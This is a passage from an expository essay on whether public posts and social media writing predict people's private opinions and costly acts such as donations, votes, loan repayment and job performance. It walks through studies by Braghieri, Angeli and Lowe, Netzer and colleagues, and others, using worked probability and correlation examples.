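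Suppose followers rate their support for the shelter in public, and readers believe them. Overstating by one point causes 0.6 units of discomfort, and overstating by two points causes 1.4. Ben cares a lot about his image and gains 0.7 units for every point of apparent support. Overstating by one point leaves him 0.1 units better off, and overstating by two leaves him no better off than answering honestly, so he adds one point. Carl gains only 0.3 units per point, so he answers honestly. If Ben's private position is 4 and Carl's is 5, both publicly report 5.

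If everyone exaggerated by one point, as Ben does, a researcher who knew this could subtract a point from each answer. But people differ in how much they care, so the researcher can't tell whether a 5 is an exaggerated 4 or an honest 5. Braghieri calls this scrambling, and distinguishes it from pooling, in which people with different views all give the same approved answer. Pooling creates ties, but scrambling can also put people in the wrong order, which is worse for a shelter that wants to rank its followers. Scrambling caused most of the information loss in the first wave.

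The model also implies that everyone answers truthfully when a topic is not very sensitive or few people will hear, because the discomfort of misstating a view then outweighs the gain in esteem. Dina's posts about dogs may well be such a case. In an extension of the model, social pressure can make statements more informative. People who understand the same words differently may mislead readers without meaning to, and the pressure can partly offset this. Theory alone therefore cannot determine how much information is lost when people write for an audience.

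### How far a post should change a prediction

Suppose that 30 of every 100 followers would donate to the shelter. Of those who would, 60% post their support, as do 20% of those who would not. That makes 18 donors and 14 non-donors who post, so the chance that someone who posts would donate is

(0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.18 ÷ 0.32 = 56%

This calculation applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability given new evidence. Now suppose the shelter becomes a popular cause, and people start to ask why their neighbours haven't said anything. Posting rises to 90% among donors and 70% among non-donors. Now 27 donors and 49 non-donors post, so seeing a post raises the probability that its author donates only from 30% to 36%. Dina may write the same post and be just as fond of the dogs as before, but her post is now much weaker evidence that she will donate.

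| | Without pressure | With pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Donors who post support | 60% | 90% |
| Non-donors who post support | 20% | 70% |
| Chance of donating after a post | 56.3% | 35.5% |
| Chance of donating after no post | 17.6% | 12.5% |
| Information about donating (bits) | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The strength of a post as evidence that someone is a donor depends on the ratio of donors' posting rate to non-donors'. Without pressure, donors are three times as likely to post as non-donors, but with pressure they are only about 1.3 times as likely. Silence becomes slightly stronger evidence that someone is not a donor, though far fewer people stay silent. Posts become weaker evidence in this example because pressure affects non-donors more than donors, much as it affected independents and Republicans more than Democrats in the experiment.

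The last row of the table gives the mutual information, the measure behind the finding that public statements are "30 to 50 percent less informative". It is the average amount by which learning one fact reduces uncertainty about another. If an outcome has probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a yes-or-no outcome is 1 bit when the chances are even and 0 when the outcome is certain. Before we see any posts, our uncertainty about whether a follower would donate is 0.88 bits. Learning who posted reduces it to an average of 0.77 bits without pressure, but only to 0.84 with pressure. The reductions are 0.11 and 0.04 bits, so pressure removes about two-thirds of the information that posting gives us about donating.

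Braghieri could not observe students' true opinions, and instead measured mutual information, which is how much their answers revealed about other facts that should be related to those opinions. In the first wave, these facts were the students' political leanings, how much they gave to the charity, and whether they later signed an anonymous petition for compulsory training on sexual harassment. The students had stated their leanings and donated before learning which condition they were in. Braghieri found that mutual information was 25% to 50% lower in public than in private. Orlando gives the range for the published study as 30% to 50%.

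Braghieri also used the San Diego students' answers about transgender athletes to predict who would donate any money to Athlete Ally. Given one donor and one non-donor at random, the prediction ranked the donor higher 83% of the time with private answers and 73% with public ones. Guessing would achieve 50%, so the public answers kept about 70% of the private answers' advantage over chance. The 30% to 50% figures above don't measure this loss of accuracy. The 83% and 73% are probably somewhat too high, because Braghieri fitted and scored each prediction on the same students. The question also matched the charity's cause closely, and posts seldom match an act so well.

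### Whether readers correct for the pressure

People who take public statements at face value learn less from them than these figures suggest. Braghieri asked a separate group of Santa Barbara students to predict the private answers after seeing the public ones, and offered a bonus for accuracy. They estimated the averages fairly well, but most failed to see that political ideology was the main influence on how much people shifted. As a result, they thought a student's public agreement revealed far more about that student's politics than it did.

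The earlier instructions included two examples of how public answers compared with private ones. A later group at San Diego, given no examples, tended to overestimate how distorted the public answers were. But when nothing drew students' attention to social image, they tended to believe what their peers said in public, according to Orlando.

*Deliberative Discourse and Information Transmission Under Social Pressure* reports two experiments with online discussions in which observers judged the spread of private opinions most accurately when the social incentives were strongest. Observers allowed for social pressure and self-censorship better than for other distortions. Both studies suggest that people can correct reasonably well for a group when the pressure is obvious, which is easier than working out how much one particular speaker has adjusted.

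A statistical model trained on both posts and donations can discount posts without a theory of why people write them. But the size of the discount depends on the conditions in which people posted. In the shelter example, a model trained on data from the quiet period would still give someone who posts a 56% chance of donating after the true figure had fallen to 36%.

### What the student sample leaves open

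The experiment covered two liberal campuses and used statements that students considered sensitive. Santa Barbara is in the 16th percentile of a ranking of American colleges from most liberal to most conservative. Volunteers in the first wave were more likely than the student body to be female, white, in the later years of their degrees, and studying the humanities or social sciences. Braghieri found that reweighting the sample to match the campus hardly changed the results, but reweighting can't show whether they would hold in a conservative town, in a workplace or among much older people.

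Students in the public condition may have felt less pressure than people do online. They only had reason to suspect that strangers at their university would see their names, whereas a post may reach an employer and remain searchable for years. But the students had to answer every question, while someone with an unpopular opinion online can choose not to post. That keeps some false statements off the record but also makes the people who do post less representative.

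The donations were also a weak test of behaviour. Only one of several hundred participants would win the $100, so promising the whole prize cost a San Diego student little more than ten cents on average. Stronger tests use posts on real platforms and larger sacrifices, for example by comparing tweets about racial justice with donations to that cause.

### Evidence that profiles are fairly honest

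In a 2010 study, Mitja Back and colleagues tested whether people's social network profiles show who they would like to be, as we might expect if they constantly performed for an audience. Strangers looked at the profiles of 236 young users in the United States and Germany and rated each owner's personality. The researchers compared these ratings with the owner's description of an ideal self and with the owner's actual personality, as measured by questionnaires and, for the Americans, friends' ratings.

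The strangers' impressions matched people's actual personalities more closely than their ideal ones. With actual personality taken into account, the ideal self did not significantly help predict the impressions. Accuracy was highest for extraversion and openness to experience, with correlations of about 0.4, and lowest for neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or upset.

This is good evidence against the view that profiles are mostly fantasy, but even the strongest of these correlations are only about as strong as the average link between attitudes and behaviour. The measure of actual personality also relied partly on what the owners said about themselves, so profiles would look accurate if their owners flattered themselves in the same way on the questionnaire. The friends' ratings reduce this problem for the Americans but don't remove it, because friends also see the image the owners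 present.

Later work suggests that people differ in how faithfully they present themselves. In a 2020 study of more than 10,000 Facebook users, Erica Bailey, Sandra Matz and colleagues compared users' descriptions of their own personalities with a computer's estimates from their likes and posts. The match was closer for some users than for others, and those users tended to report greater satisfaction with life. As in the signalling model, this variation in self-presentation makes it hard to apply one correction to everybody.

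Back's and Braghieri's results are compatible because they concern different things. The strangers in Back's study judged a broad trait from a whole profile, including photographs and messages accumulated over time. Many of those details are hard to fake in front of friends, and one exaggeration matters less among so many. The students in Braghieri's study each answered a few questions on which one answer was clearly safer, and some moved towards it. Even then, the shifts were small on average, and the public answers still predicted donations better than chance.

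Dina's page could therefore give strangers an accurate idea of how sociable she is but mislead them about her view of a cause that everyone she knows supports. Her personality has shaped hundreds of posts on many subjects, but she may have mentioned the cause only once, the week all her friends were posting about it.

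## Whether public statements are followed by costly acts

Even a post from a week like that may reveal something about what its writer will do. To find out how much, researchers have to match a person's public statement to something the same person did on a related subject. Angeli and Lowe (2025), in *Virtue Signals*, did this with American academics who had tweeted about racial justice. The title refers to the suspicion that people make moral statements in public mainly to look good.

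### A student asks for a meeting

Angeli and Lowe began with 18,514 non-Black academics at leading universities who had been active on Twitter in 2020. They called an academic vocal if at least one of their tweets or retweets between January 2020 and March 2022 contained a phrase such as "racial justice", "black lives" or "george floyd", and silent otherwise. About 63% were vocal. A phrase search doesn't separate support from opposition, so they also read the tweets of 450 academics. None of these academics opposed racial justice in their tweets, and two questioned efforts to promote it. However, only 74% of the vocal academics had posted supportive tweets, as had 13% of the silent ones. These labelling errors probably make the tweets look less informative than they are.

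In May 2022, 11,450 of the academics each received one email from an invented student asking for an online meeting about graduate study. In this kind of study, called an audit experiment, researchers send similar requests that differ in who appears to be asking. A random half of the students had distinctively Black names and the rest had distinctively white ones. The gender of the name also varied at random, as did whether the student mentioned being the first in the family to go to college. A meeting takes about twenty minutes and mostly benefits the student, so agreeing to one is a costly act, though a small one.

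| Share who accepted the meeting | White student | Black student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent academics | 29.5% | 24.2% | −5.3 points |
| Vocal academics | 31.3% | 33.2% | +1.9 points |
| All academics | 30.6% | 29.8% | −0.8 points |

Academics as a whole treated Black and white students about equally, but only because vocal academics favoured Black students and silent academics favoured white students. The gap between vocal and silent academics was 7.2 points, far more than chance would explain. A Black student who wrote to a vocal academic was 37% more likely to get a meeting than one who wrote to a silent academic. Vocal academics who devoted a below-average share of their tweets to the subject treated Black and white students alike, while those who devoted a larger share favoured Black students by 3.2 points.

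Vocal academics might have replied with their reputations in mind, since colleagues notice a diverse research group. Angeli and Lowe tested this with the sentence about being first in the family to attend college, a trait much less visible to colleagues than race or gender. Vocal academics favoured those students too, by 5.8 points, while silent academics did not. The tweets seem to indicate a wish to help disadvantaged students more than a habit of treating everyone equally. White men who didn't mention being first in their family did slightly worse with vocal academics than with silent ones (24.3% against 28.7%), although that difference could be due to chance.

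Academics invented this kind of experiment, so some may have recognised it. While the emails were going out, an economist tweeted a suspicion that they were part of an experiment, and Angeli and Lowe stopped sending them. The result would be misleading if vocal academics were more likely to recognise the experiment and then accepted Black students to avoid looking prejudiced. Angeli and Lowe calculated that at least 11.2% of vocal academics would have had to recognise it to produce the whole gap, even if those who did accepted only Black students. The results also hardly changed when they left out social scientists, who know the method best.

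People who are fair about meetings may not be fair in other acts. Ajzenman, Ferman and Sant'Anna (2025), in *Discrimination in the Formation of Academic Networks*, created 80 automated accounts that posed as PhD students and followed 6,920 users in a Twitter community of economists. The users followed white students back 12% more often than Black students. Dolan (2024), in *Racial bias in social media connections crosses political lines, study finds*, describes another Twitter experiment in which users across political affiliations also followed Black accounts back less often.

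### What a tweet adds to other information

Women, social scientists and Democratic donors were especially likely to tweet about racial justice. Someone who knew a professor's gender, field and political donations might therefore predict the reply without reading any tweets. Even if people who post behave differently from people who don't, their posts may not improve a prediction that already uses their demographics and politics.

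Angeli and Lowe tested both claims, and also collected records of other conduct that an academic could not have adjusted for an experiment.

| Outcome | Silent academics | Difference for vocal academics | Same difference with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of Black students minus acceptance of white students | −5.3 points | +7.3 points | +5.3 points |
| Average rating by students, from 1 to 5 | 3.72 | +0.11 | +0.05 |
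| Has done research on a racial topic | 8% | +12 points | +4 points |
| Share of co-authors who are Black | 2.05% | +0.84 points | +0.60 points |
| Had left Twitter by March 2025 | 15% | +9 points | +6 points |

The controls include how much each academic tweets, their gender, race and rank, and their university and department. They account for roughly a quarter of the difference in meetings and up to two-thirds of the other differences, but every difference remains statistically significant. For the meetings, Angeli and Lowe also controlled for the political slant of the news each academic engaged with, the politicians they followed and their campaign donations, and the result barely changed. A student can therefore learn something about a professor from tweets about racial justice that they could not learn from the professor's politics.

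The other rows are weaker evidence. Their controls don't include political views, which probably matter a lot for leaving Twitter. Academics started to leave when Elon Musk took over, and departures were highest in left-leaning departments. People who study racism may tweet about their own papers, in which case the tweets and the research are partly the same thing. The co-author figures depend on a language model's guesses about race from names, and the difference is less than one co-author in a hundred. Much of this conduct also came before or alongside the tweets, so the tweets predict it only in the statistical sense.

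In a 2005 audit study, Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian compared what 156 employers said about hiring former offenders with how they treated such applicants, and found that the statements did not predict the treatment. The employers gave their views in a survey rather than in public posts. The sample was also so small that the study could easily have missed a difference of the size Angeli and Lowe found.

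### Gifts of money

An academic's reply is visible to the student who receives it. To measure a fully private act, Angeli and Lowe recruited 1,704 non-Black Americans who used Twitter and gave them an extra $5 for answering a survey. Participants could donate any part of the $5 to the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and gave $1.56 on average. They could then retweet an NAACP message, and the researchers checked on Twitter whether they did.

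The 222 people who retweeted gave an average of $2.24, 53% more than the $1.46 that everyone else gave. They had chosen their gift a moment earlier, so some may have retweeted to be consistent with it. But Angeli and Lowe also read what 854 of the participants had tweeted between May and October 2020, more than three years before most of them took the survey. Those who had tweeted in support of racial justice gave an average of $2.10, also 53% more than the $1.37 the rest gave. They still gave more after the researchers accounted for gender, age, race, income and political views.

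These averages conceal a great deal of overlap. The published percentages allow us to reconstruct roughly who gave what:

| | Gave nothing | Gave part | Gave all $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retweeted (222 people) | 52 (23%) | 117 (53%) | 53 (24%) |
| Did not retweet (1,482 people) | 607 (41%) | 670 (45%) | 205 (14%) |

Nearly a quarter of those who retweeted gave nothing, and about four in five of the most generous people didn't retweet. A fundraiser would do well to approach the retweeters first, but would miss most of the donors by approaching only them.

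For a prediction about one person, it helps to express such differences as correlations. When both the statement and the act are yes-or-no matters, the correlation is

difference in rates × √(q(1 − q) ÷ p(1 − p))

where q is the share of people who made the statement and p is the share who acted. Among academics who heard from a Black student, 62% were vocal and about 30% accepted. The difference in acceptance was 9 points, so the correlation is 0.09 × √(0.235 ÷ 0.209), or roughly 0.10. Official records of campaign donations give a somewhat higher figure: 36.2% of vocal academics gave to Democratic committees, compared with 20% of silent ones, which is a correlation of 0.17. The correlation between retweeting and the size of the NAACP gift can't have been higher than about 0.16.

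These correlations are well below the average of 0.29 that Weigel and Newman found between environmental attitudes and single acts, partly because a yes-or-no label leaves out most of what people wrote and a reply to one email is a noisy measure of how someone treats students. Because each academic received only one email, the experiment can show how groups of professors differ but not whether any particular professor discriminates. A student who wrote to 100 vocal academics instead of 100 silent ones could expect nine more meetings, but any given academic in either group would still probably not agree to meet.

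Participants in the NAACP study were also giving away money that someone had just handed them. *The Structure of Online Activism* (Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich, 2014) examined donations of people's own money. It used the full records of Save Darfur, a Facebook page on which 1.2 million people declared their support for a campaign about the mass killings in western Sudan. Of the members who joined at least 300 days before the records ended, 99.76% never donated through the page. By comparison, appeals by post typically bring donations from 2% to 8% of recipients.

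The tiny share of donors in the records doesn't prove that joining meant nothing. Members may have given in other ways, and the campaign did raise over $1 million by post in a single year. Lewis and his colleagues also didn't compare members with non-members. If non-members were even less likely to give, then joining did help predict giving.

A correlation between posting and giving also doesn't mean that posting makes people more generous. Angeli and Lowe cite a 2023 laboratory experiment by Amanda Bonheur in which participants gave less to racial justice charities if they could post their support. Dina's posts could be a good sign that she cares about the shelter even if writing them makes her feel that she has already done her part.

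### Votes

Voting is easier to check than most acts, because American voter files record who voted, though not for whom. Linking those records to social media accounts is difficult. *An analysis of replies to Trump's tweets* (2020) describes a panel of about 1.5 million Twitter users whom researchers had linked to registration records. The links are probably more than 90% accurate, but they cover only about 0.5% of the voters on file. Wrong links attach some people's posts to strangers' votes, so if one link in ten is wrong, a real difference in turnout will look about a tenth smaller than it is.

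*Online engagement with 2020 election misinformation and turnout in the 2021 Georgia* (Green, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) used the linked Twitter accounts of 40,000 registered voters to identify who had liked or shared tweets that promoted or rejected Donald Trump's false claims of fraud in 2020. In the two Georgia Senate runoffs that followed, people who rejected the claims voted slightly more often than expected, and people who promoted them voted slightly less often.

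That test was demanding because the researchers had already accounted for each person's voting history, demographics, likely party and activity on Twitter. A like or retweet could only help predict what these left unexplained. Endorsing fraud claims is also only loosely connected to voting. Someone who believes an election was stolen might stay at home because voting seems pointless, or vote out of anger. The tweets do seem to have been sincere, since people in a separate sample who endorsed the fraud claims on Twitter were significantly more likely to endorse them in a survey.

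General political activity online is an unreliable sign that someone votes. Göbel (2021), in *Voting and Social Media-Based Political Participation*, linked Florida's voter records to Twitter and found that people throughout the electorate were politically involved there, including those most likely to abstain from voting. Some of the usual differences in turnout by age and party were reversed in online participation.

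### When an audience weakens the evidence

The signalling model predicts that statements are less informative when people feel pressure to speak, so tweets should be most informative when few people are watching or expecting them. Angeli and Lowe tested this prediction in three ways.

A white police officer murdered George Floyd, a Black man, on 25 May 2020. In the next five weeks, 49% of the audited academics tweeted about racial justice, up from 17% earlier in the year, and some academics were publicly criticized for staying silent. From July to November the share was 38%. The researchers compared the percentage of each academic's tweets that concerned racial justice in each period with the academic's reply to the email two years later. Each extra percentage point before the murder was associated with treatment of Black students, relative to white students, that was about 3 points better.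 The difference was 1.2 points for tweets from July onwards, but only 0.17 points for tweets from the five weeks after the murder. When the analysis included both periods after the murder, tweets from those five weeks had no detectable additional predictive value.

The contrast is less stark than it looks. If everyone's percentage had tripled during those weeks, each percentage point would predict a third as much, even though the tweets would distinguish between academics just as well as before. Measuring only whether an academic tweeted at all avoids this problem, although that measure has its own flaws. By that measure, tweets from the later months were 57% more informative than tweets from the weeks after the murder, but the difference was not statistically significant. So the claim that tweets from those weeks were almost uninformative applies mainly to someone who can also see whether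 the person kept tweeting after the pressure eased.

Angeli and Lowe also compared kinds of tweet. People get credit for an original tweet, whereas a retweet mainly draws attention to someone else. Retweets, quotations and replies predicted how academics treated Black students, but original tweets did not, which is surprising if effort is a sign of sincerity. However, only about 1 in 430 tweets was an original one about racial justice, so the estimate for original tweets is very imprecise, and they could be just as informative as the others.

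Finally, the researchers compared retweets with private opinions. Participants in the NAACP study also rated their support for the organisation in confidence, from 0 to 100. The researchers counted a rating of 79 or more as support because 221 people met that threshold, almost exactly the number who had retweeted. These private supporters gave $1.01 more than other participants, while those who retweeted gave $0.78 more. By this measure, retweeting was 23% less informative than the private rating, but chance could also explain this gap. Any loss of information seems to have come from people who gave nothing, since 7.9% of them retweeted but only 5.8% expressed strong support in private. There was little sign that generous people avoided retweeting out of modesty.

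All three comparisons point in the direction the theory predicts, though none is conclusive by itself. Research on other platforms fits the same pattern. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed most of its adult American users a button marked "I Voted". *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports that some users also saw the faces of friends who had clicked it. Seeing the faces raised the share who clicked from 17.96% to 20.04%, or about 2.1 points, but raised turnout in official records by only 0.39 points. Most of the extra clicks must therefore have come from people whose voting had not changed. Some had presumably voted anyway, so their clicks were still accurate evidence of voting. Others may not have voted, and we can't tell from these figures how many.

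In the Save Darfur records, people who had joined without an invitation had about 3.6 times the odds of donating compared with people recruited by another member, though both groups had made the same public declaration. The uninvited members probably cared more to begin with, so their declaration was better evidence that they would donate. Similarly, a post Dina writes unprompted should count for more than one she shares because her sister asked her to.

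### What readers make of such posts

Angeli and Lowe described their email experiment to 1,752 doctoral students, told them how often silent and vocal academics had accepted white students, and asked them to predict the rates for Black students. About three-quarters expected vocal academics to favour white students, but these academics slightly favoured Black students. Participants were better at judging how much the two groups of academics differed, and their average estimate was not far off. However, only 29% gave an answer within the margin of error of the true difference, and roughly half thought the tweets revealed little or nothing. Black and non-Black participants made similar errors, as did liberals and moderates.

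Braghieri's undergraduates were often too trusting of public statements, whereas these doctoral students were too cynical. Angeli and Lowe suggest this may be because cases of hypocrisy are easier to remember than cases of consistency. The students' cynicism may help keep the tweets informative, because people have less reason to make moral statements they don't mean if readers give them little credit for it. If it became widely known that such tweets can be trusted, more people with little interest in racial justice might write them.

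## What writing reveals without stating it

Details that few people think about, such as how often they mention next month, may also help predict what they do. The psychologist Robert Thorstad writes in *People’s tweets predict their decisions* (Atlas of Science) that someone who writes a lot about sport probably likes sport, but that researchers have also used posts to predict extraversion and depression in people who never mentioned either. He told The Emory Wheel, a student newspaper, that people write most tweets on the spur of the moment and don't seem to be monitoring themselves. If so, concern for social image should affect these details less than it affects opinions, such as those tweeted by a professor who wants to appear committed to racial justice.

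### From words to a prediction

Suppose the shelter wants to predict donations from everything its followers write, including posts that have nothing to do with dogs. It first needs a group of people whose posts and donations it can see. It then turns each person's posts into numbers, either by counting words or by using a language model to compute an embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Finally, it fits a statistical model to find the combination of numbers that best separates donors from non-donors, so nobody has to guess in advance which words will matter.

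The shelter must then test the model on other people. If it checks 1,000 words unrelated to giving, about 50 will still pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance. For example, four generous followers might all happen to mention parsnips. A model that treats parsnips as a sign of generosity will do well on those four, but not on anyone new.

### How far ahead people's tweets look

In *A big data analysis of the relationship between future thinking and decision-making*, Thorstad and Wolff (2018) started from a theory instead of searching thousands of words. They proposed that people whose thoughts reach further into the future are more willing to wait for rewards and less willing to take risks. Their earlier paper, *Temporal Horizons and Decision-Making* (2016), explains how they first measured this.

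A program with 112 rules about words and grammar sorted tweets into those about the future, the past and the rest. Its labels matched human readers' labels on 77% of sentences, while the readers agreed with one another on 86%. In tweets about the future, the program searched for 58 expressions of time and converted them into minutes, so that "tomorrow" became 1,440. A person's temporal horizon was the average of these times across their tweets, on a logarithmic scale. It was usually short, about two days for the people in one experiment.

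In that experiment, participants who had shared their Twitter names made 60 choices between a smaller sum now and $100 later, such as $60 today or $100 in six months. In another experiment, participants earned points by inflating a balloon on a screen, but lost that balloon's points if it burst before they stopped. The researchers also compared the average horizon of tweets from each US state with an index of smoking, binge drinking, drunk driving, seatbelt use, and state spending on schools and highways.

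| Outcome in the 2016 paper | Sample | Correlation with a longer horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to wait for the larger sum | 102 people | 0.20 |
| Number of balloons burst | 56 people | −0.32 |
| Average inflation of balloons that did not burst | 56 people | −0.23 (not significant) |
| Index of risky behaviour | US states | −0.47 |

The results for individuals are imprecise. With 102 people, a correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value from about 0.01 to 0.38. For the balloon experiment, the researchers simplified the measure to count only references to tonight and tomorrow, so a "long horizon" there meant little more than writing about tomorrow relatively often.

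The 2018 paper again found both links, using a more sophisticated program to recognise expressions of time. AAU's *Using Social Media to Study Human Behavior*, an article about the research, reports that willingness to wait was related only to how far ahead people wrote about, not to how often they wrote about the future rather than the past. Thorstad and Wolff also analysed tweets by more than 38,000 people to see whether horizons last. Two tweets by the same person were more alike than tweets by different people, but the resemblance faded as the time between them grew. A person's horizon is therefore partly stable but also varies over time, so Dina's tweets from an exhausting week could misrepresent her usual horizon.

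The state-level correlation is the largest in the table, but it is the least relevant to Dina. Averaging thousands of tweets removes most of the noise in any one person's writing, and a pattern between states may not hold between people within a state. The correlation also fell to −0.35 when New Jersey alone was excluded. States with longer horizons were more liberal, although the 2018 result held after controlling for politics and income. In that later analysis, spending on things like schools and parks was not significantly linked to horizons.

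### Loan requests and repayment

Managing a debt is very different from waiting for money in an experiment. Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein (2019), in *When Words Sweat*, studied loans of up to $25,000 on Prosper, an American website where people lend to strangers. Borrowers could write whatever they liked in a text box. Of the 122,479 requests posted between April 2007 and October 2008, lenders funded 19,446, and borrowers defaulted on 35% of those loans.

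The researchers reduced words such as "borrowed" and "borrowing" to a common stem, and kept the 1,052 words and word pairs that appeared in at least 400 requests. They then calculated how prominent each one was in each request:

weight = (uses of the word ÷ length of the request) × (log(all requests ÷ requests with the word) + 1)

A word used twice in a 100-word loan request gets a weight of 0.02 if every request contains it, but 0.11 if only one request in a hundred does. The researchers fitted a combination of five statistical models to nine-tenths of the loans and tested it on the remaining tenth. They repeated this with a different tenth each time until they had tested every loan.

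The next table shows how often the models gave a random defaulter a higher risk score than a random borrower who repaid. The correlations are approximate conversions of these rates, which assume that the risk scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

| Information in the model | Defaulter ranked as riskier | Approximate correlation with default |
|---|---|---|
| None (guessing) | 50% | 0 |
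| Text only | 66.7% | 0.28 |
| Financial and demographic data | 70.7% | 0.35 |
| Both | about 72.6% | 0.38 |

A few unverified sentences were almost as informative as a credit grade, a debt ratio, an interest rate and the other data combined. Most of that information overlapped, since adding the text to the other data improved the ranking by only about two percentage points. Even so, an investor who put $1,000 into each of the thousand most promising loans would have earned $57,571 more by using the text to help choose them.

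Borrowers who later defaulted wrote more about their families and hardships, and pleaded more for help. The word "god" was twice as likely to appear in their loan requests as in those of borrowers who repaid. By the same calculation as for posts about the shelter, if we know nothing else about a borrower, seeing "god" in the request raises the chance of default from 35% to about 52%. "Reinvest" was 4.8 times as likely to appear in the requests of borrowers who repaid, and seeing it lowers the chance of default to about 10%. Borrowers who repaid tended to write about years, and defaulters about days and months, which fits the research on temporal horizons.

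The defaulters' style resembled that of liars in other studies, with more references to other people and fewer to themselves. But Netzer and colleagues don't claim that the defaulters meant to deceive anyone. The borrowers may have believed they would repay while playing down how difficult their situation was.

The study is a favourable case for prediction from text for two reasons. Borrowers were writing about the same loan whose repayment the model had to predict, so the text was far more closely related to the outcome than a stranger's tweets would be to their savings. And much of the useful text directly disclosed relevant facts, such as a divorce or a payday loan. Default is also only partly a choice. People who lose their jobs may default even though they intended to pay, and a model that predicts this has learned more about their circumstances than their preferences.

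### Facebook profiles and job performance

Employers who look up applicants online hope to learn how they would perform at work from writing that is mostly about other things. Van Iddekinge, Lanivich and colleagues (2016), in *Social Media for Selection?*, tested whether this helps. They saved the Facebook profiles of 416 students who were about to look for jobs, and 86 recruiters rated the students' suitability and skills from the profiles alone. About a year later, supervisors rated how well 142 of the students performed in their new jobs.

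The correlations between the recruiters' overall ratings and performance ranged from −0.13 to −0.04, and none was distinguishable from zero. The recruiters' ratings also did not predict who would leave the job. Students' self-reported admission test scores had a correlation of 0.20 with overall performance, and a questionnaire about their confidence in their abilities had a correlation of 0.27, so the supervisors' ratings of performance were not simply too noisy to predict.

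One explanation is that recruiters saw different things in the same page. When a second recruiter rated 90 of the students, the agreement on suitability was only 0.23. Averaging many recruiters' ratings would remove some of that noise, but probably not enough to make the ratings useful. At the upper limit of the study's margin of error, one recruiter's suitability rating has a correlation of 0.09 with overall performance, and correcting for the disagreement between recruiters raises that only to about 0.2. In *What's on job seekers' social media sites?*, Zhang, Van Iddekinge and colleagues (2020) trained recruiters to use a more structured procedure and found no apparent improvement, though with only 81 people.

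The recruiters may have focused on the wrong details. Of the 36 students with the lowest suitability ratings, 19 had used profane language and 17 had photographs of parties or drinking, neither of which necessarily matters at work. A statistical model trained on the performance ratings might have found better clues in the same pages, so the study is stronger evidence against relying on recruiters' impressions of Facebook profiles than against using the profiles as data.

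### Why a known trait says little about one choice

Fernandez (2022) asks why Facebook ratings don't predict job performance, even though social media activity predicts personality and personality predicts job performance.

The first link is real but moderate. A 2018 meta-analysis by Azucar and colleagues found that traces on social media, including likes and pictures as well as posts, correlated with questionnaire measures of personality at between 0.29 for agreeableness and 0.40 for extraversion. Language models have not clearly made the link much stronger. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-4 interviewed people to assess their personalities, and its assessments correlated with standard measures at up to 0.443. Those people were answering questions chosen to reveal their personality, which people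 seldom do when they post. Li and colleagues conclude that language models can't yet replace established psychological tests where the stakes are high, partly because their results are less stable over time.

Suppose a model estimates Dina's agreeableness from her posts with a correlation of 0.4, and agreeableness has a correlation of 0.2 with giving to the shelter on a particular day. If the posts are related to the gift only through agreeableness, we can multiply:

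0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08

The estimate from her posts then explains less than 1% of the variance in giving that day. This is slightly too low, because noise in the personality questionnaire weakens both links. If the questionnaire's reliability is 0.80, the corrected correlation is 0.08 ÷ 0.80 = 0.10.

The same arithmetic applies to the recruiters' data. Their ratings of students' intelligence and writing correlated 0.23 with the students' test scores, and test scores correlated 0.20 with performance. The product is about 0.05, and the actual correlation between the ratings and performance was 0.00. A sample of 142 people is too small to distinguish the two. Two respectable correlations can easily multiply to one too weak to detect, which explains much of Fernandez's puzzle.

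This reasoning depends on the assumption that the writing adds nothing to the prediction once we know the trait. Without that assumption, with correlations of 0.4 and 0.2, the correlation between the posts and the gift could be anywhere from −0.82 to 0.98. The assumption clearly fails if Dina writes that she has just lost her job. It also fails if a borrower mentions a payday loan. Such cases are a good reason to train a model directly on the choice we want to predict instead of estimating personality first.

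Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational Analysis of 100K Choice Dilemmas* that patience measured in experiments correlates only weakly with financial and health behaviour. A tweet that modestly predicts how someone chooses between $60 now and $100 later may therefore predict very poorly whether they pay into a pension.

### Reasons in accounts of difficult decisions

People also write at length about choices they have not yet made. Bhatia and colleagues collected more than 100,000 of these dilemmas, mostly from Reddit forums where users ask strangers for advice. They had a language model identify the two options in each post and list three benefits and three drawbacks of each. People who checked a sample judged about 90% of these reasons accurate. The researchers then used embeddings to score every option on 207 attributes from earlier research, such as money, safety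 and loyalty. The language model only had to extract reasons, not answer as a particular person.

To turn the scores into a prediction, the researchers used a standard model of choice:

value of an option = sum of (weight the person gives an attribute × the option's score on it)

Suppose Dina can stay near her sister or take a better-paid job in another city. Staying scores 0.9 for family and 0.2 for money, while moving scores 0.2 for family and 0.9 for money. If she gives family a weight of 0.8 and money a weight of 0.3, staying has a weighted total of 0.78 and moving has 0.43, so the model predicts that she stays.

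Recruited participants then rated their preferences in eight forum dilemmas that set family closeness against financial prudence. With weights fitted to each participant, the model explained 24% of the variance in that person's ratings. But randomly generated attributes explained 14%, because a model with several adjustable weights can fit eight answers fairly well by chance. In a stricter test, the method predicted how different people would rate one dilemma from their ratings of similar ones. It explained 14% of the variance, and 17% in a second study about marriage and money, while age and gender explained less than 2%.

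In two further studies, participants wrote down their thoughts about a dilemma. A language model counted how many of these thoughts favoured each option, and the balance explained 34% of the variance in preferences in one study and 17% in the other, equivalent to correlations of about 0.58 and 0.41. These are the highest correlations in this section between writing and an individual's choices. The participants were writing about the decision itself, while they were considering it.

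But all these choices were hypothetical, and the people making them had not written the Reddit posts. The researchers did not find out what the posters eventually did. A personal agent could use the method to lay out the considerations in Dina's account of her dilemma, but it would still need evidence of how she weighs them, such as her earlier choices.

### New platforms, periods and groups

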